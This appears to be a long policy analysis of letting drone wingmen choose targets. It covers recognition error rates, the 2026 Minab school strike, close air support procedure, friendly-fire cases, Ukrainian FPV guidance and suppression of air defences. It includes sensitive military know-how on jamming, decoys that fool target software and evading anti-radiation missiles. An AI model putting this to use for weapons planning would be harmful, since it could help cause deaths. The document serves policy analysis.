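The formula treats f as a fixed number, but an enemy can raise it. Suppose 100 of the 700 other objects are decoys, and the software mistakes 60 per cent of them for targets. It then makes 60 false declarations among the decoys and 12 among the remaining 600 objects, and one attack in five is a mistake. The enemy would also study which decoys worked and build more of them. Tests without decoys would not reveal this weakness.

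Using more aircraft may not help either. Suppose two drones must both identify an object as a target before either fires, and p is 0.3. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about the same object only 4 times in 10,000, and about one attack in 970 would be a mistake. But two drones with the same software and a similar view will tend to make the same error, and in the worst case one attack in 21 would still be a mistake. The mistakes will also come in clusters. A fleet might fly for weeks without an error and then attack several farm vehicles of an unfamiliar kind in one night. A second drone with different software or a different kind of sensor would be a better check.

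Time over the target also matters, because the formula assumes that the software classifies each object once. A drone that circles for an hour may classify the same truck fifty times. If each classification carried an independent 2 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one false declaration would be 64 per cent. The true figure would be lower because repeated looks at one truck resemble each other, but a long patrol still gives the software more opportunities to be wrong.

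The formula also counts every mistake equally. An attack on an inflatable tank wastes a missile, while an attack on a bus may kill everyone aboard. Two missions with the same error rate can therefore need very different rules. The commander also has only an estimate of p, based on intelligence, and it can be out of date.

### Target recognition outside its training conditions

Engineers usually measure s and f on images similar to the ones used to train the software. A neural network learns whatever patterns separate one label from another in its training images, even ones unrelated to the target. If every picture of one tank type comes from the same field, the network may learn to recognize the field instead of the tank. It will then score well on other pictures from that field and badly on pictures taken elsewhere.

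Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built *ATRNet-STAR*, a test of this problem, from more than 190,000 radar images of 40 types of vehicle. Researchers had long relied on a much smaller collection from the 1990s, on which many programs scored almost perfectly. The new collection varies the surroundings, viewing angle and radar settings, so researchers can train a program under some conditions and test it under others. Programs recognised vehicles less accurately when the test conditions differed from the training conditions. The images show vehicles on the ground, so the results are limited evidence of how well software would recognise aircraft against open sky.

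Military examples are older and less detailed. In 2021 Defense One reported an Air Force general's account of an experimental program trained to find a single missile seen at an angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was correct about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence score was 90 per cent. A rule that lets a drone fire when its confidence score exceeds a set level, such as the 95 per cent in the tanker example, would give little protection against that kind of error.

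Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the software in Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to around 30 per cent. Recognition software has probably improved since then, but the Air Force does not appear to have published error rates for its drone wingmen.

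Air forces can reduce the problem by collecting images in more places and seasons and training software to refer unfamiliar objects to a person. The Cove proposes a simple office procedure that would also help, in which staff attach a warning to any recommended target if the software has recently changed or if nobody can say what data trained it. The warning would not stop the strike, but it would trigger extra paperwork and a review afterwards. Procedures like this suit a headquarters better than an aircraft that has to decide by itself.

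### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood beside a naval complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The strike was part of an air campaign, with no ground battle around the town, so a planner who considered only the risk to friendly troops would have seen almost no danger.

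The school stood on land that had once belonged to the military compound, and the US database still classified it as part of the compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One US analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site had changed years before anyone authorised the attack, so the age of the information matters as well as the delay between authorisation and attack. A commander who launches a strike one minute after authorising it may still be relying on a description that is ten years old.

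A UN fact-finding mission said that child-oriented murals, school signs and playground areas made the building easy to identify, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It concluded that the American failure to update the database and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reported that the mission also found the US had acted on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That would be a second mistake, in addition to the outdated classification.

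The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school itself and had not strayed from the base next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Greater accuracy would have made no difference, because the missiles hit the building that people had chosen.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that haste had contributed to the mistake. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners had to finish their lists quickly. The Pentagon had also cut its specialists in preventing civilian harm, from ten to one at the command that ran the attack. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Such a review was customary but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

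The same officials said some staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, which combines more than 150 sources of data. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. The published accounts do not say that Maven misread an image of the school or ordered the strike by itself. After the attack, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some anomalies. Software may therefore help people verify targets even on missions where nobody would trust it to choose them.

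The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The Pentagon has not released its own report, and senior officials intend to withhold it until after November's US elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

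The mission also judged a strike that day on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd to be indiscriminate, in this case because it found that the missile, which scatters tungsten pellets, was too imprecise to use there whatever its intended target. It said the strike had killed or injured 22 civilians. US Central Command denies that its forces attacked Lamerd.

If the reported times are right, the number of children in the school at Minab may have been changing by the minute shortly before the attack. The first air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A resident who had spoken to four people with direct knowledge of the attack told Amnesty that staff began calling parents at about ten o'clock to ask them to collect their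 children. Planners could not have known in advance how many children would be inside, but they could have found out years earlier that the building was a school.

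## Close air support and fire near friendly troops

In close air support (CAS), friendly soldiers are by definition near the target, whereas no American soldier was near the school at Minab to say what the building had become. A terminal attack controller, who is usually with those friendly soldiers, normally has to clear the aircraft to release its weapons. The pilot still has to find the target and decide whether to go ahead. If a drone wingman chose its own targets on this mission, its software would take over from both the controller and the pilot.

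The US manual for close air support is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3*. It first came out in 1995, and a new edition followed in 2019 (*Less Is More*, by the A-10 pilot Brady, 2021). The Air Force has cut the details of how to carry out close air support from its own manual because they repeated other publications, according to its *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-03, Counterland Operations*.

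### From the request to the assessment

Suppose a machine gun in a farmhouse has stopped a platoon 400 metres away. The platoon's controller uses a dedicated radio network to request an aircraft. Intermediate headquarters listen and can object, and if none does, the request is approved. This approval covers only sending the aircraft, which still needs permission to fire.

When two jets arrive, the pilots report their weapons, their sensors and how long they can stay. The controller describes the enemy, the friendly positions and any anti-aircraft weapons nearby, then gives them a "game plan". This includes the type of control (explained below) and whether the pilots must find the target themselves or may bomb a set of coordinates.

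The attack briefing that follows has nine lines, always in the same order. Lines 1 to 3 give the pilots a starting point, a heading and a distance to the target. Lines 4 to 6 give the target's elevation, description and location. Line 7 covers how someone will mark the target, perhaps with smoke or a laser, and since 2014 it has also covered guidance for the weapon. Line 8 gives the position of the nearest friendly troops, and line 9 gives the direction in which the pilots should leave. The controller then adds restrictions, such as a direction of attack that keeps stray bombs away from the platoon.

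The pilots read back at least the elevation, the location and the restrictions. For a bomb that flies to coordinates, they should read these from the weapon or the aircraft's computer, not from their notes, so that the controller hears the numbers the bomb will use. Elevation matters because bombs arrive at a slant. If a bomb descends at 45 degrees and the elevation is wrong by 50 metres, it will land about 50 metres from the target.

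The controller and the pilot then make sure that they mean the same object, a step called correlation. The controller usually starts with something large, such as a river, and works down to the farmhouse. A good controller also asks the pilot to describe details that the briefing left out. If the pilot reports a red tractor in the yard and the controller can see one too, they are probably looking at the same building. Many controllers carry a receiver that shows them the video from the aircraft's camera, which makes correlation quicker.

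As the first jet turns towards the farmhouse, its pilot announces the attack. The words "cleared hot" permit the pilot to release a weapon on that run but don't oblige them to. Anyone who sees a problem can call "abort". A bomb dropped from 6,000 metres takes about 35 seconds to fall, and the 2014 edition added advice on stopping an attack after release. If the bomb is laser-guided, the person aiming the laser may be able to steer it towards empty ground, but a satellite-guided bomb can't be redirected this way.

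After the attack, the controller and the pilot assess the damage, and the controller may ask for another attack. The machine gun might have stopped firing because the bomb killed its crew or because they moved next door.

Software can shorten this conversation without removing either person. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to cut the wait for close air support from as much as an hour to six minutes by connecting the controller's tablet to the aircraft. In a 2015 trial, a missile hit its target just over four minutes after the controller began the request. The U.S. Air Force has since added "digitally aided" close air support to its manual on attacking ground forces. Sending the briefing as data prevents people from mishearing a number, but it doesn't correct a number that was wrong to begin with.

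### "Danger close" and who accepts the risk

A bomb that lands exactly on target can still injure friendly soldiers. US forces call an attack "danger close" when friendly soldiers are inside the distance at which one weapon has a 1-in-1,000 chance of incapacitating a person. This distance is longer for a large bomb than for a small rocket.

When an attack is danger close, the controller has to tell the pilots, and the ground commander they are supporting has to accept the risk. The commander does this by giving their initials, which the controller reads to the pilots over the radio. Neither the pilots nor the controller can accept the risk for the commander.

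The 1-in-1,000 chance of incapacitation applies to each soldier and each weapon, so the total risk grows with both. If 30 soldiers are all at that distance, the chance that one bomb incapacitates at least one of them is about 3 per cent. With four bombs it rises to about 11 per cent. A commander may accept that risk if the enemy is about to overrun the platoon, but refuse it if the soldiers can walk away. The decision depends on what the commander thinks will happen without the bombs, which no sensor on the aircraft can measure.

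Commanders do accept some of this risk in advance. Before the enemy attacks, defending units plan "final protective fires", a barrage close in front of their own trenches. Gunners work out the aim beforehand and fire on a signal. This is a better precedent for automation than most because the defenders are dug in at known positions and the barrage covers a fixed strip of ground, but a person who can see the assault still gives the signal.

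### Types 1, 2 and 3 control

The three types of control differ in what the controller has to see and how much one clearance covers.

| Type | What one clearance covers | What the controller needs | Words of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | One attack | To see both the attacking aircraft and the target | "Cleared hot" |
| Type 2 | One attack | To follow the target by eye or through another source, such as a scout or a camera | "Cleared hot" |
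| Type 3 | Several attacks in one engagement, within stated restrictions | To follow the engagement, often through other people's reports, and be able to stop it | "Cleared to engage" |

Type 1 control lets the controller check by eye that the aircraft is pointing at the enemy. Type 2 suits attacks at night, in bad weather or from high altitude, when the controller can't see the aircraft. The ground commander and the controller choose a type according to the risk, and they can change it during the mission.

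Under Type 3, a controller might clear two pilots to attack armoured vehicles between a canal and a road for the next 15 minutes, always flying from west to east. The pilots choose which vehicles to attack and when, and they report when they begin and when they have finished. The controller listens and can stop the attacks.

On paper, this closely resembles the hypothetical order for guarding a tanker aircraft, with its target class, area and time limit. Supporters of pre-authorising drone attacks near troops can fairly point out that US doctrine does not require the controller to approve every bomb.

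But Type 3, like kill boxes, fails as a precedent because a person still looks at each target before firing. Here that person is the pilot, who has heard the situation update and will have to explain any mistake. The pilot might notice a red cross on the last vehicle in the column, or see that the crew of another has climbed out with their hands up.

The comparison works better if a pilot stays between the controller and the drones. Suppose the controller gives a Type 3 clearance to an F-35 pilot who has two drones. The pilot picks each target vehicle on the screen, and a drone drops the bomb. Humans make as many decisions as they do today, although the pilot may be looking at a worse picture from farther away. Doctrine would need fairly little change to allow this.

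CAS procedures are also used for some attacks that don't need them. Brady (2020) described a strike based on a real one from the campaign against Islamic State. The aircrew had found a convoy 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops. People on the ground hundreds of kilometres from the target controlled the strike by satellite radio. They used Type 2 control and told the crew to drop one bomb at a time, 30 seconds apart. Brady considered this a misuse of CAS because there was no risk of hitting friendly troops.

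If he is right, an air force could loosen control over many attacks on ground forces without loosening it for close air support itself. The 40 kilometres removed only the risk to friendly troops, so someone would still have to establish that the convoy was hostile and that civilians weren't travelling with it.

### Why a person may stay in each attack

In December 2024, two Air Force officers defended human responsibility in general terms, without discussing CAS in particular. Lt. Col. Philip Jackson, who commanded an F-35 test squadron, said "I need a human to be responsible" when lives are at stake, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*. He expected more autonomy to change the pilot's place in the chain but not to remove the pilot from it. Gen. David Allvin, then the service's chief of staff, also favoured teams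 of people and machines over an all-drone air force.

*Cockpit or Command Center*, a study by a researcher and three serving officers at CSIS, a Washington institute, compares imagined campaigns. It concludes that people close to the fighting should direct drone wingmen in close air support, because conditions on the ground change too quickly for a distant command centre. The study doesn't examine whether software could choose targets near troops. Joint doctrine does require human approval, from a controller who clears the attack and a commander who accepts the danger-close risk. That doctrine was written for crewed and remotely piloted aircraft, so it is evidence of what commanders insist on now but doesn't show what they would accept from a better machine.

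The rest of the case is inference from how ground fighting works. Soldiers don't always report when they move. A squad walking at 5 km/h covers about 400 metres in five minutes, which is the distance between the platoon and the farmhouse in the earlier example. An attack that was safe when the controller approved it could therefore hit friendly soldiers five minutes later. Civilians are even harder to allow for, because they don't carry radios or tell the controller where they are going.

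Software also has trouble identifying people who are targets only because of what they intend to do. US rules of engagement let troops respond to "hostile intent" as well as to an attack. A man on a roof with a phone may be directing mortar fire or calling his family. Soldiers who have watched the street all morning may know that mortar rounds land two minutes after he appears, and that he went inside when a patrol left. They can still be wrong, but they have evidence that a newly arrived drone lacks.

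There are also good arguments against requiring a controller's approval. The controller may be under fire with a poor view of the target while the aircraft has a clear one. Under Type 2 control, the controller may have only the same video that the software receives. There are also too few controllers for every small unit. When none is available, US doctrine already allows a soldier without controller training to call for air support, and the aircrew must then do more to make sure the attack is correct. An army fighting across a long front with its radios jammed might lose more soldiers while waiting for clearance than to a drone's mistakes.

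Settling that trade-off requires knowing how often the software would confuse the two sides. Even a low error rate could produce many mistakes, because the area around a platoon contains many people and vehicles that are not lawful targets. Both sides may also drive captured vehicles and wear similar muddy clothes, so better cameras would prevent only some of these mistakes.

### Two mistakes with people in full control

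On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 crew aiming at a Taliban position dropped a 2,000-pound (about 900 kg) satellite-guided bomb on a command post north of Kandahar, Afghanistan. The bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers and several of their Afghan allies, and slightly wounded Hamid Karzai, the country's next leader. A senior defence official explained the mistake to the Washington Post in March 2002.

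The air controller had used a satellite navigation receiver to work out the target's coordinates, first for a Navy jet and then for the bomber, whose crew needed them in a different format. The battery died after the second calculation. When he replaced it, the receiver came back on showing its own position, as designed. The controller didn't realise this and passed those coordinates to the bomber.

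The bomb then went to the coordinates people had given it. A read-back could not have caught the error, because the crew would have correctly repeated the wrong numbers. From high altitude, they were also unlikely to recognise the people below as Americans. A drone ordered to strike those coordinates would have done the same, but without a crew who might have wondered why the target had moved.

A simple program could have helped by comparing the target's location with the controller's own and warning both the controller and the crew if the two were almost identical. It would only need to subtract one set of coordinates from the other, not recognise targets. It should warn people rather than block the attack, because troops being overrun have occasionally called for fire on their own position.

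The second case is harder for software. On the night of 9 June 2014, in the southern Afghan province of Zabul, a B-1B bomber killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier. The six had moved away from the main group to higher ground and were firing from there. People on the ground and in the aircraft mistook their muzzle flashes for the enemy's.

The soldiers wore infrared strobes on their helmets so that friendly aircraft could recognise them. The B-1B's main camera, in its targeting pod, could not detect the strobes because they flash just beyond visible red, while the camera picks up heat at much longer wavelengths. The crew's night-vision goggles could show strobes, but the bomber was circling too far away for the goggles to work. The crew reported seeing no strobes, and the controller treated this as evidence that the men were hostile.

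US Central Command's investigation blamed several people for failing to carry out the basics of close air support. It said they had poor awareness of where the friendly soldiers were, failed to identify the target properly and communicated ineffectively. They went through the steps of the procedure, with a briefing and a clearance, but each seems to have thought that someone else had ruled out friendly troops.

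Some invented numbers show how badly the missing strobes could mislead the crew. Suppose the men on the ridge were equally likely to be friends or enemies, and the crew believed the pod would detect a friendly strobe 95 times in 100. Seeing no strobe would raise the crew's estimate that the men were enemies from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent. But the pod could not detect the strobes at all, so seeing none gave the crew no information, and the estimate should have stayed at 50 per cent.

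Software would have done better than the crew only if its designers had known that the pod could not detect the strobes. A program that listed each sensor's limits could have alerted the crew to ignore the missing strobes. A target-recognition program whose designers assumed, as the crew did, that the pod could detect them would have repeated the mistake with a high confidence score on every aircraft that carried it. The thermal picture would hardly have helped, since it accurately showed armed men firing at night. Small transmitters that report each soldier's position might have saved the troops, provided that the aircraft received the reports and the positions were current.

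These cases show that human approval alone does not prevent mistaken attacks. In both, people approved the attack based on false information from a device they did not fully understand. Automating the approval would not have corrected that information, but automating some of the earlier checks might have exposed the mistake. Air forces could therefore use more software in close air support for years without letting it choose a target.

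### Front-line drones that finish the attack themselves

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence against keeping people in control until the end of an attack. Soldiers on both sides wear video goggles to steer small first-person-view (FPV) drones into their targets. The video often breaks up in the last few hundred metres, because a jammer is protecting the target or because trees or a hill block the drone's radio signal as it descends.

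Engineers have responded with software that guides the drone over the last stretch of its flight. The operator draws a box around a target on the screen. The software searches for the same pattern in each new frame of video, measures how far it has drifted from the centre and steers the drone to bring it back. From then on, the drone doesn't need the radio link. The simplest versions don't identify the target, so they would track a shed in the same way as a tank.

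Most FPV drones miss without automated guidance. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. A month later, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported that automating the approach raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. She wrote that units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her drone counts are consistent with her success rates, since an attack that works 12 per cent of the time takes about eight attempts on average.

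These figures do not come from a controlled trial. Bondar drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, who want foreign money and sales, and CSIS takes donations from defence companies. Crews may also save the more expensive drones for clear weather and easy targets. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module for FPV drones, has claimed up to a fourfold improvement, which is close to Bondar's range but comes from the seller. An improvement is easy to believe because the software removes a known cause of failure, but its size is much less certain.

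The number of these drones was still small in 2025. In July, Auterion, an American-German company, said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That was enough for less than 1% of the roughly 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy in 2025. Other companies sold similar kits, so the total was certainly higher.

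A person selected the target in the attacks these figures describe, so the drones would count as semi-autonomous under the US definitions, as fire-and-forget missiles do. At 100 km/h, an FPV drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, about half the time the bomb in the earlier example takes to fall. Pilots and controllers have always accepted a short period without control when dropping bombs. Ukraine's experience is strong evidence that software can finish an attack that a person has begun, but it adds little to the case for letting software choose whom to attack near friendly troops.

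The difference could shrink. An operator who sees a blurred shape for two seconds before the video fails has barely selected it. The software may also lose the pattern in smoke and fix on something else nearby, and nobody can then correct it. Russia's V2U can reportedly find targets without any operator, but there seem to be no reliable figures on how often it attacks the wrong thing. Neither army appears to publish how often its drones hit its own soldiers, although a CAS planner would need those numbers most.

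A mistaken strike with an FPV drone also does less harm than one with a bomb. If the drone hits the wrong trench, it may kill the few people in it, but a bomb could kill a platoon. An FPV drone typically carries a kilogram or two of explosive, whereas a standard 500-pound bomb contains almost 90 kg.

Both armies also get around jamming by connecting the drone to its operator with a long, thin optical fibre that unreels in flight. The operator keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, and a fast jet could not use one. Still, its popularity suggests that many front-line units would rather have a working link than a drone that can operate without one.

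### Plans to use drone wingmen for this mission

The US Air Force does not appear to have announced a plan to use CCAs for close air support. FlightGlobal reported that later increments should add ground attack, which is more definite than Gen. Wilsbach's "maybe, maybe not", but ground attack covers much more than close air support. General Atomics presented a ground-attack design called Gambit 6 in November 2025 and listed its roles as electronic warfare, attacks on air defences and deep strikes.

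Anduril has begun to prepare its YFQ-44A Fury for ground attack anyway. The company mounted air-to-ground weapons on one of the aircraft to check that they fit, TWZ reported in September 2026. They included a 500-pound guided bomb, a 250-pound one and pods of 2.75-inch rockets, according to Báo Mới's *UAV chiến đấu YFQ-44A Fury 'mở rộng hỏa lực' với vũ khí*. Anduril said it had not yet flown the aircraft with any of them. The prototype has two weapon stations under its wings, and the production version should have four.

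Il Giornale's *Un drone da combattimento controllato da un caccia F-22* reported in October that the Fury had already carried inert free-fall bombs in trials. That conflicts with Anduril's statement unless the flights took place in the few weeks between the two reports. Anduril is more likely to be right about its own aircraft. Either way, GSMinfo's *Американський безпілотний винищувач FQ-44 Fury отримає бомби та крилаті ракети* pointed out that a fit check shows only that a weapon physically fits the aircraft and works with its systems.

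Some of these weapons would suit CAS. GSMinfo identified the larger bomb as the GBU-54, which can follow a laser or fly to coordinates. A controller on the ground could point the laser at the farmhouse, and the drone would only need to bring the bomb within range. The rockets come in guided and unguided versions, and their small warheads allow attacks closer to friendly troops. Anduril says the Fury can carry an external targeting pod. Without a camera like the pod's, the drone could attack coordinates but could not take part in correlation.

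Uncrewed aircraft have supported ground troops for years, so close air support does not require a pilot on board. A controller can brief the remote crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, who read back the coordinates like any other aircrew. It is unclear who would take that briefing for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). The pilot of a nearby fighter could, but would also be flying a jet and managing several drones. The CCA's software could repeat the coordinates perfectly, but it could not alert the controller that something about the target looked wrong unless it had been trained to detect such problems.

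CSIS suggests leaving out the fighter pilot and letting controllers on the ground direct the drones. In its scenario, enemy troops have landed on a beach and are trying to break out and capture an airport, with artillery and air defences moving up behind them. Controllers near the front take charge of CCAs to stop the advance, making the controller's position "a kind of cockpit". The drones would be directed by someone who can see the battle and knows where the friendly soldiers are. But that person would choose the target, check it and clear the attack alone, without a pilot who might question the order.

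## Suppression of enemy air defences

An enemy missile battery may be 80 km behind the front, where no friendly soldier can see it and direct a pilot to it, as a ground controller can in close air support. But an aircraft can detect the battery's radar whenever it transmits. Since the 1960s, air forces have fired missiles that home on these transmissions. One kind of drone already searches for radars and attacks them without a further order, so people have been approving these attacks in advance for decades.

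### How an air defence network works

Most air defence networks consist of search radars, tracking radars, missile launchers and the command posts that connect them. A search radar sweeps a wide area, often by turning its antenna once every five to ten seconds, and shows roughly where aircraft are. Officers in a command post combine reports from several radars, decide which aircraft are hostile and assign each of those to a missile battery.

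The battery's tracking radar then points a narrow beam at the aircraft and measures its position many times a second, accurately enough to guide a missile. After launch, some radars send steering commands to the missile, while others illuminate the aircraft so the missile can home on the reflection. Many newer missiles carry their own small radar and need help from the ground for only part of the flight.

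An air defence battery's equipment can be spread over several kilometres. In some systems, one radar vehicle serves several launchers, so losing the radar disables them all. The Russian Buk has a radar on each of its main launch vehicles, so a single vehicle can keep fighting after the rest of the battery is destroyed. Some crews can also track aircraft with cameras, which give off no signal.

An attacker can suppress an air-defence battery without destroying it, by keeping it from shooting while friendly aircraft are within its range. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO aircraft fired 743 anti-radiation missiles, but NATO confirmed destroying only three of Yugoslavia's roughly 25 mobile SA-6 batteries, according to the RAND analyst Benjamin Lambeth. Many crews survived by keeping their radars off, which also made their missiles much less effective. Yugoslav air defences shot down two crewed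 NATO aircraft in 78 days.

### Four ways to suppress it

Jamming hides an aircraft's echo in radio noise or feeds the radar false echoes. The Strategist's *New USAF focuses* describes the wider aims of electronic warfare as blinding or deceiving the enemy's sensors and disrupting its weapon guidance and communications.

Jamming is stronger when the jammer is closer to the radar. A radar pulse travels to the aircraft and back, so its echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while the jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. If an aircraft carrying its own jammer halves its distance from the radar, the echo becomes 16 times stronger but the jamming only 4 times stronger. At some point the echo exceeds the jamming and the radar can detect the aircraft again, which engineers call burn-through.

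A separate aircraft can delay burn-through by jamming from closer to the radar. All else being equal, a 100-watt jammer 10 km away has the same effect as a 10,000-watt jammer 100 km away. Few commanders would send a crew to circle 10 km from a working missile battery, but more might send a drone.

A decoy imitates the radar echo of a fighter or bomber so that defenders waste missiles on it or switch on hidden radars. In June 1982 Israel sent decoy drones towards Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrian crews turned on their radars and fired, and Israeli forces then destroyed most of the batteries within hours. Drone wingmen could have a similar effect simply by being numerous. The Congressional Research Service wrote that a fleet with CCAs could help win air superiority by overwhelming air defences.

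An anti-radiation missile homes on a radar's signal. The crew can respond by switching the radar off, which missile designers have tried to counter in several ways. The British ALARM missile, now retired, could climb high above the battery and descend slowly under a parachute in case the radar came back on. Newer American missiles use satellite navigation to keep heading for the place the signal came from, and one type also has a small radar to find the vehicle at the end of the flight.

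Launchers that give off no signal are harder to find. An aircraft has to recognise them with a camera or an imaging radar and can then attack them with ordinary bombs or missiles. The software would have to tell a launcher under a net from a lorry under a net, just as it would have to tell tanks from trucks in other ground attacks. These attacks lack the advantages of hunting by radio signal, so a good argument for pre-authorising attacks on transmitting radars does not necessarily apply to their launchers.

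### HARM and Harpy

The main American anti-radiation missile is the AGM-88 HARM, which entered service in the 1980s. A crew can fire it at a known site or at a radar they find during the flight.

Planners load the type and position of a known site's radar before take-off. The pilot fires the missile towards that position, sometimes while the radar is still off. If the radar starts transmitting during the missile's flight, the missile homes on it. If the radar stays off, the original HARM has no signal to follow and will probably miss, but the battery is out of action while the bombers pass, which may be the pilot's only aim.

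In flight, a receiver on the missile or the aircraft picks up a radar's signal and compares it with a library of known radars. The pilot sees the radar's likely type and direction, selects it and fires. The whole process may take a few seconds.

Either shot would normally count as semi-autonomous under US policy, because a person has selected the target. The Pentagon's directive also includes missiles that lock on after launch, as long as crews follow procedures that make it likely the missile's sensor will detect only the selected targets. A shot at a silent site depends on that condition, because the missile may instead attack a second radar of the same type if one starts up nearby.

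The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition that soldiers launch from a container on a truck. Before launch, they program it with the types of radar it may attack and the area to search. It then needs no further orders and can fly over the area for hours. When it detects a signal from one of those radar types, it dives on the radar and explodes. If the radar switches off during the dive, the Harpy can climb away and resume its search.

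Under the US definitions, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon system because it selects the radar after launch. A lawyer could argue that a person chose "every radar of this type in this valley" as a specific target group. That argument is much weaker than it would be for a pilot who chose four bombers visible on a display, because the person launching the Harpy may not know whether the valley contains any such radars.

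Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, explained this boundary in his 2018 book *Army of None* by comparing the HARM with the Harpy. Much of the difference comes from how long each weapon can fly. A HARM is in the air for a few minutes at most and can't travel far from where the pilot aimed it, while a Harpy can still be searching long after the intelligence behind its launch has gone out of date.

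The Harpy shows that armed forces have accepted advance permission for attacks on radars, but not that they prefer it. The same company later produced the Harop, which can send video to an operator who picks the target and can call off the dive. The United States worked on its own loitering anti-radar weapon, Tacit Rainbow, in the 1980s but cancelled it in 1991.

One permission could also allow more attacks by a CCA than by a Harpy, which destroys itself in its only attack. A CCA could carry several missiles, attack several sites and return to rearm, so a mistake in its library could cause several wrong attacks in a night.

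### The case for permission in advance

A military radar is among the easiest targets for software to recognise while it transmits. A receiver measures the signal's frequency, the length of its pulses, the interval between them and the way the beam moves. A tracking radar that holds a narrow beam on an aircraft behaves very differently from most civilian equipment. The software does not have to infer anyone's intentions, as it would with a man on a roof holding a phone.

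Air defence crews also leave little time to approve an attack. Zoltán Dani, who commanded the Yugoslav battery that shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft in March 1999, later said that he had limited his crew to about 20 seconds of radar transmission at a time. A pilot who needs 15 seconds to study a display could use up most of that time.

Whether those seconds matter would depend on how far the drone is from the radar. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tracking radar switches on, its crew fires ten seconds later, and their missile takes another 30 seconds to reach a fighter. A nearby drone carries an anti-radiation missile that flies at 700 metres a second. If the software fires five seconds after the radar switches on, the drone's missile has 35 seconds to hit the radar before the fighter is hit, so it can be fired from up to about 24 km away. If a pilot takes 15 seconds longer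 to approve the shot, that range falls to 14 km.

In this example, a drone less than 14 km from the radar has time to wait for the pilot's approval, and one more than 24 km away will be too late even with advance permission. Advance permission saves the fighter only when the drone is between those distances. A late hit may still protect the next aircraft, and the radar crew may switch it off as soon as they see a missile coming. But the enemy's missile may carry its own radar and continue towards the fighter without help from the ground. Air forces could gain as much by keeping their drones closer to the target as by no longer requiring the pilot's approval.

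Jamming is a stronger reason for pre-authorisation, because a pilot can't approve a shot if the request never arrives. Drones on this mission fly towards the area where the enemy has most reason to jam them. American researchers have worked on the problem for years. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* lists a research project on operating together in a "denied environment" among six forerunners of the CCA.

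Advocates of drones also mention the danger to aircrews. During the Vietnam War, US crews who hunted missile sites flew within range so that the radars would switch on. A drone can take that risk instead. The risk is a good reason to remove the pilot from the aircraft, but it doesn't settle who should approve the shot, because a pilot 50 km away can approve it safely while the link works.

Long-range batteries often sit well behind the front, where an attack is unlikely to hit friendly troops. This is less true of short-range systems, which travel with the soldiers they protect.

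### Who argues for it

No US or NATO official appears to have argued publicly that CCAs should attack radars without approval for each shot. The closest is a general argument by Col. Kevin Anderson, a US Air Force F-16 pilot with experience in suppressing air defences. In *The Missing Pieces of NATO’s Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, Anderson (2025) wrote that in most of the literature a person authorises any attack, but that NATO "must prepare" for warfare with the human out of the loop.

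Anderson did not apply that conclusion to radars. In his example, a reconnaissance drone finds a target and alerts a fighter pilot, who sends a nearby CCA to attack it or to suppress air defences. The pilot therefore starts the attack, but it is unclear from the example whether the pilot also approves the shot. He also described the usual arrangement as a "human on the loop" who provides authority for attacks. Many others would call that "in the loop", so it is unclear from the term how much control he had in mind.

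He argues that software could follow many existing rules of engagement because they already contain numbers or lists, such as geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets, safe-distance charts and estimates of civilian harm. Engineers could test whether a drone obeyed such rules before anyone trusted it in combat. That helps with rules about places and distances, but a safe-distance chart works only if the drone knows what is at each location.

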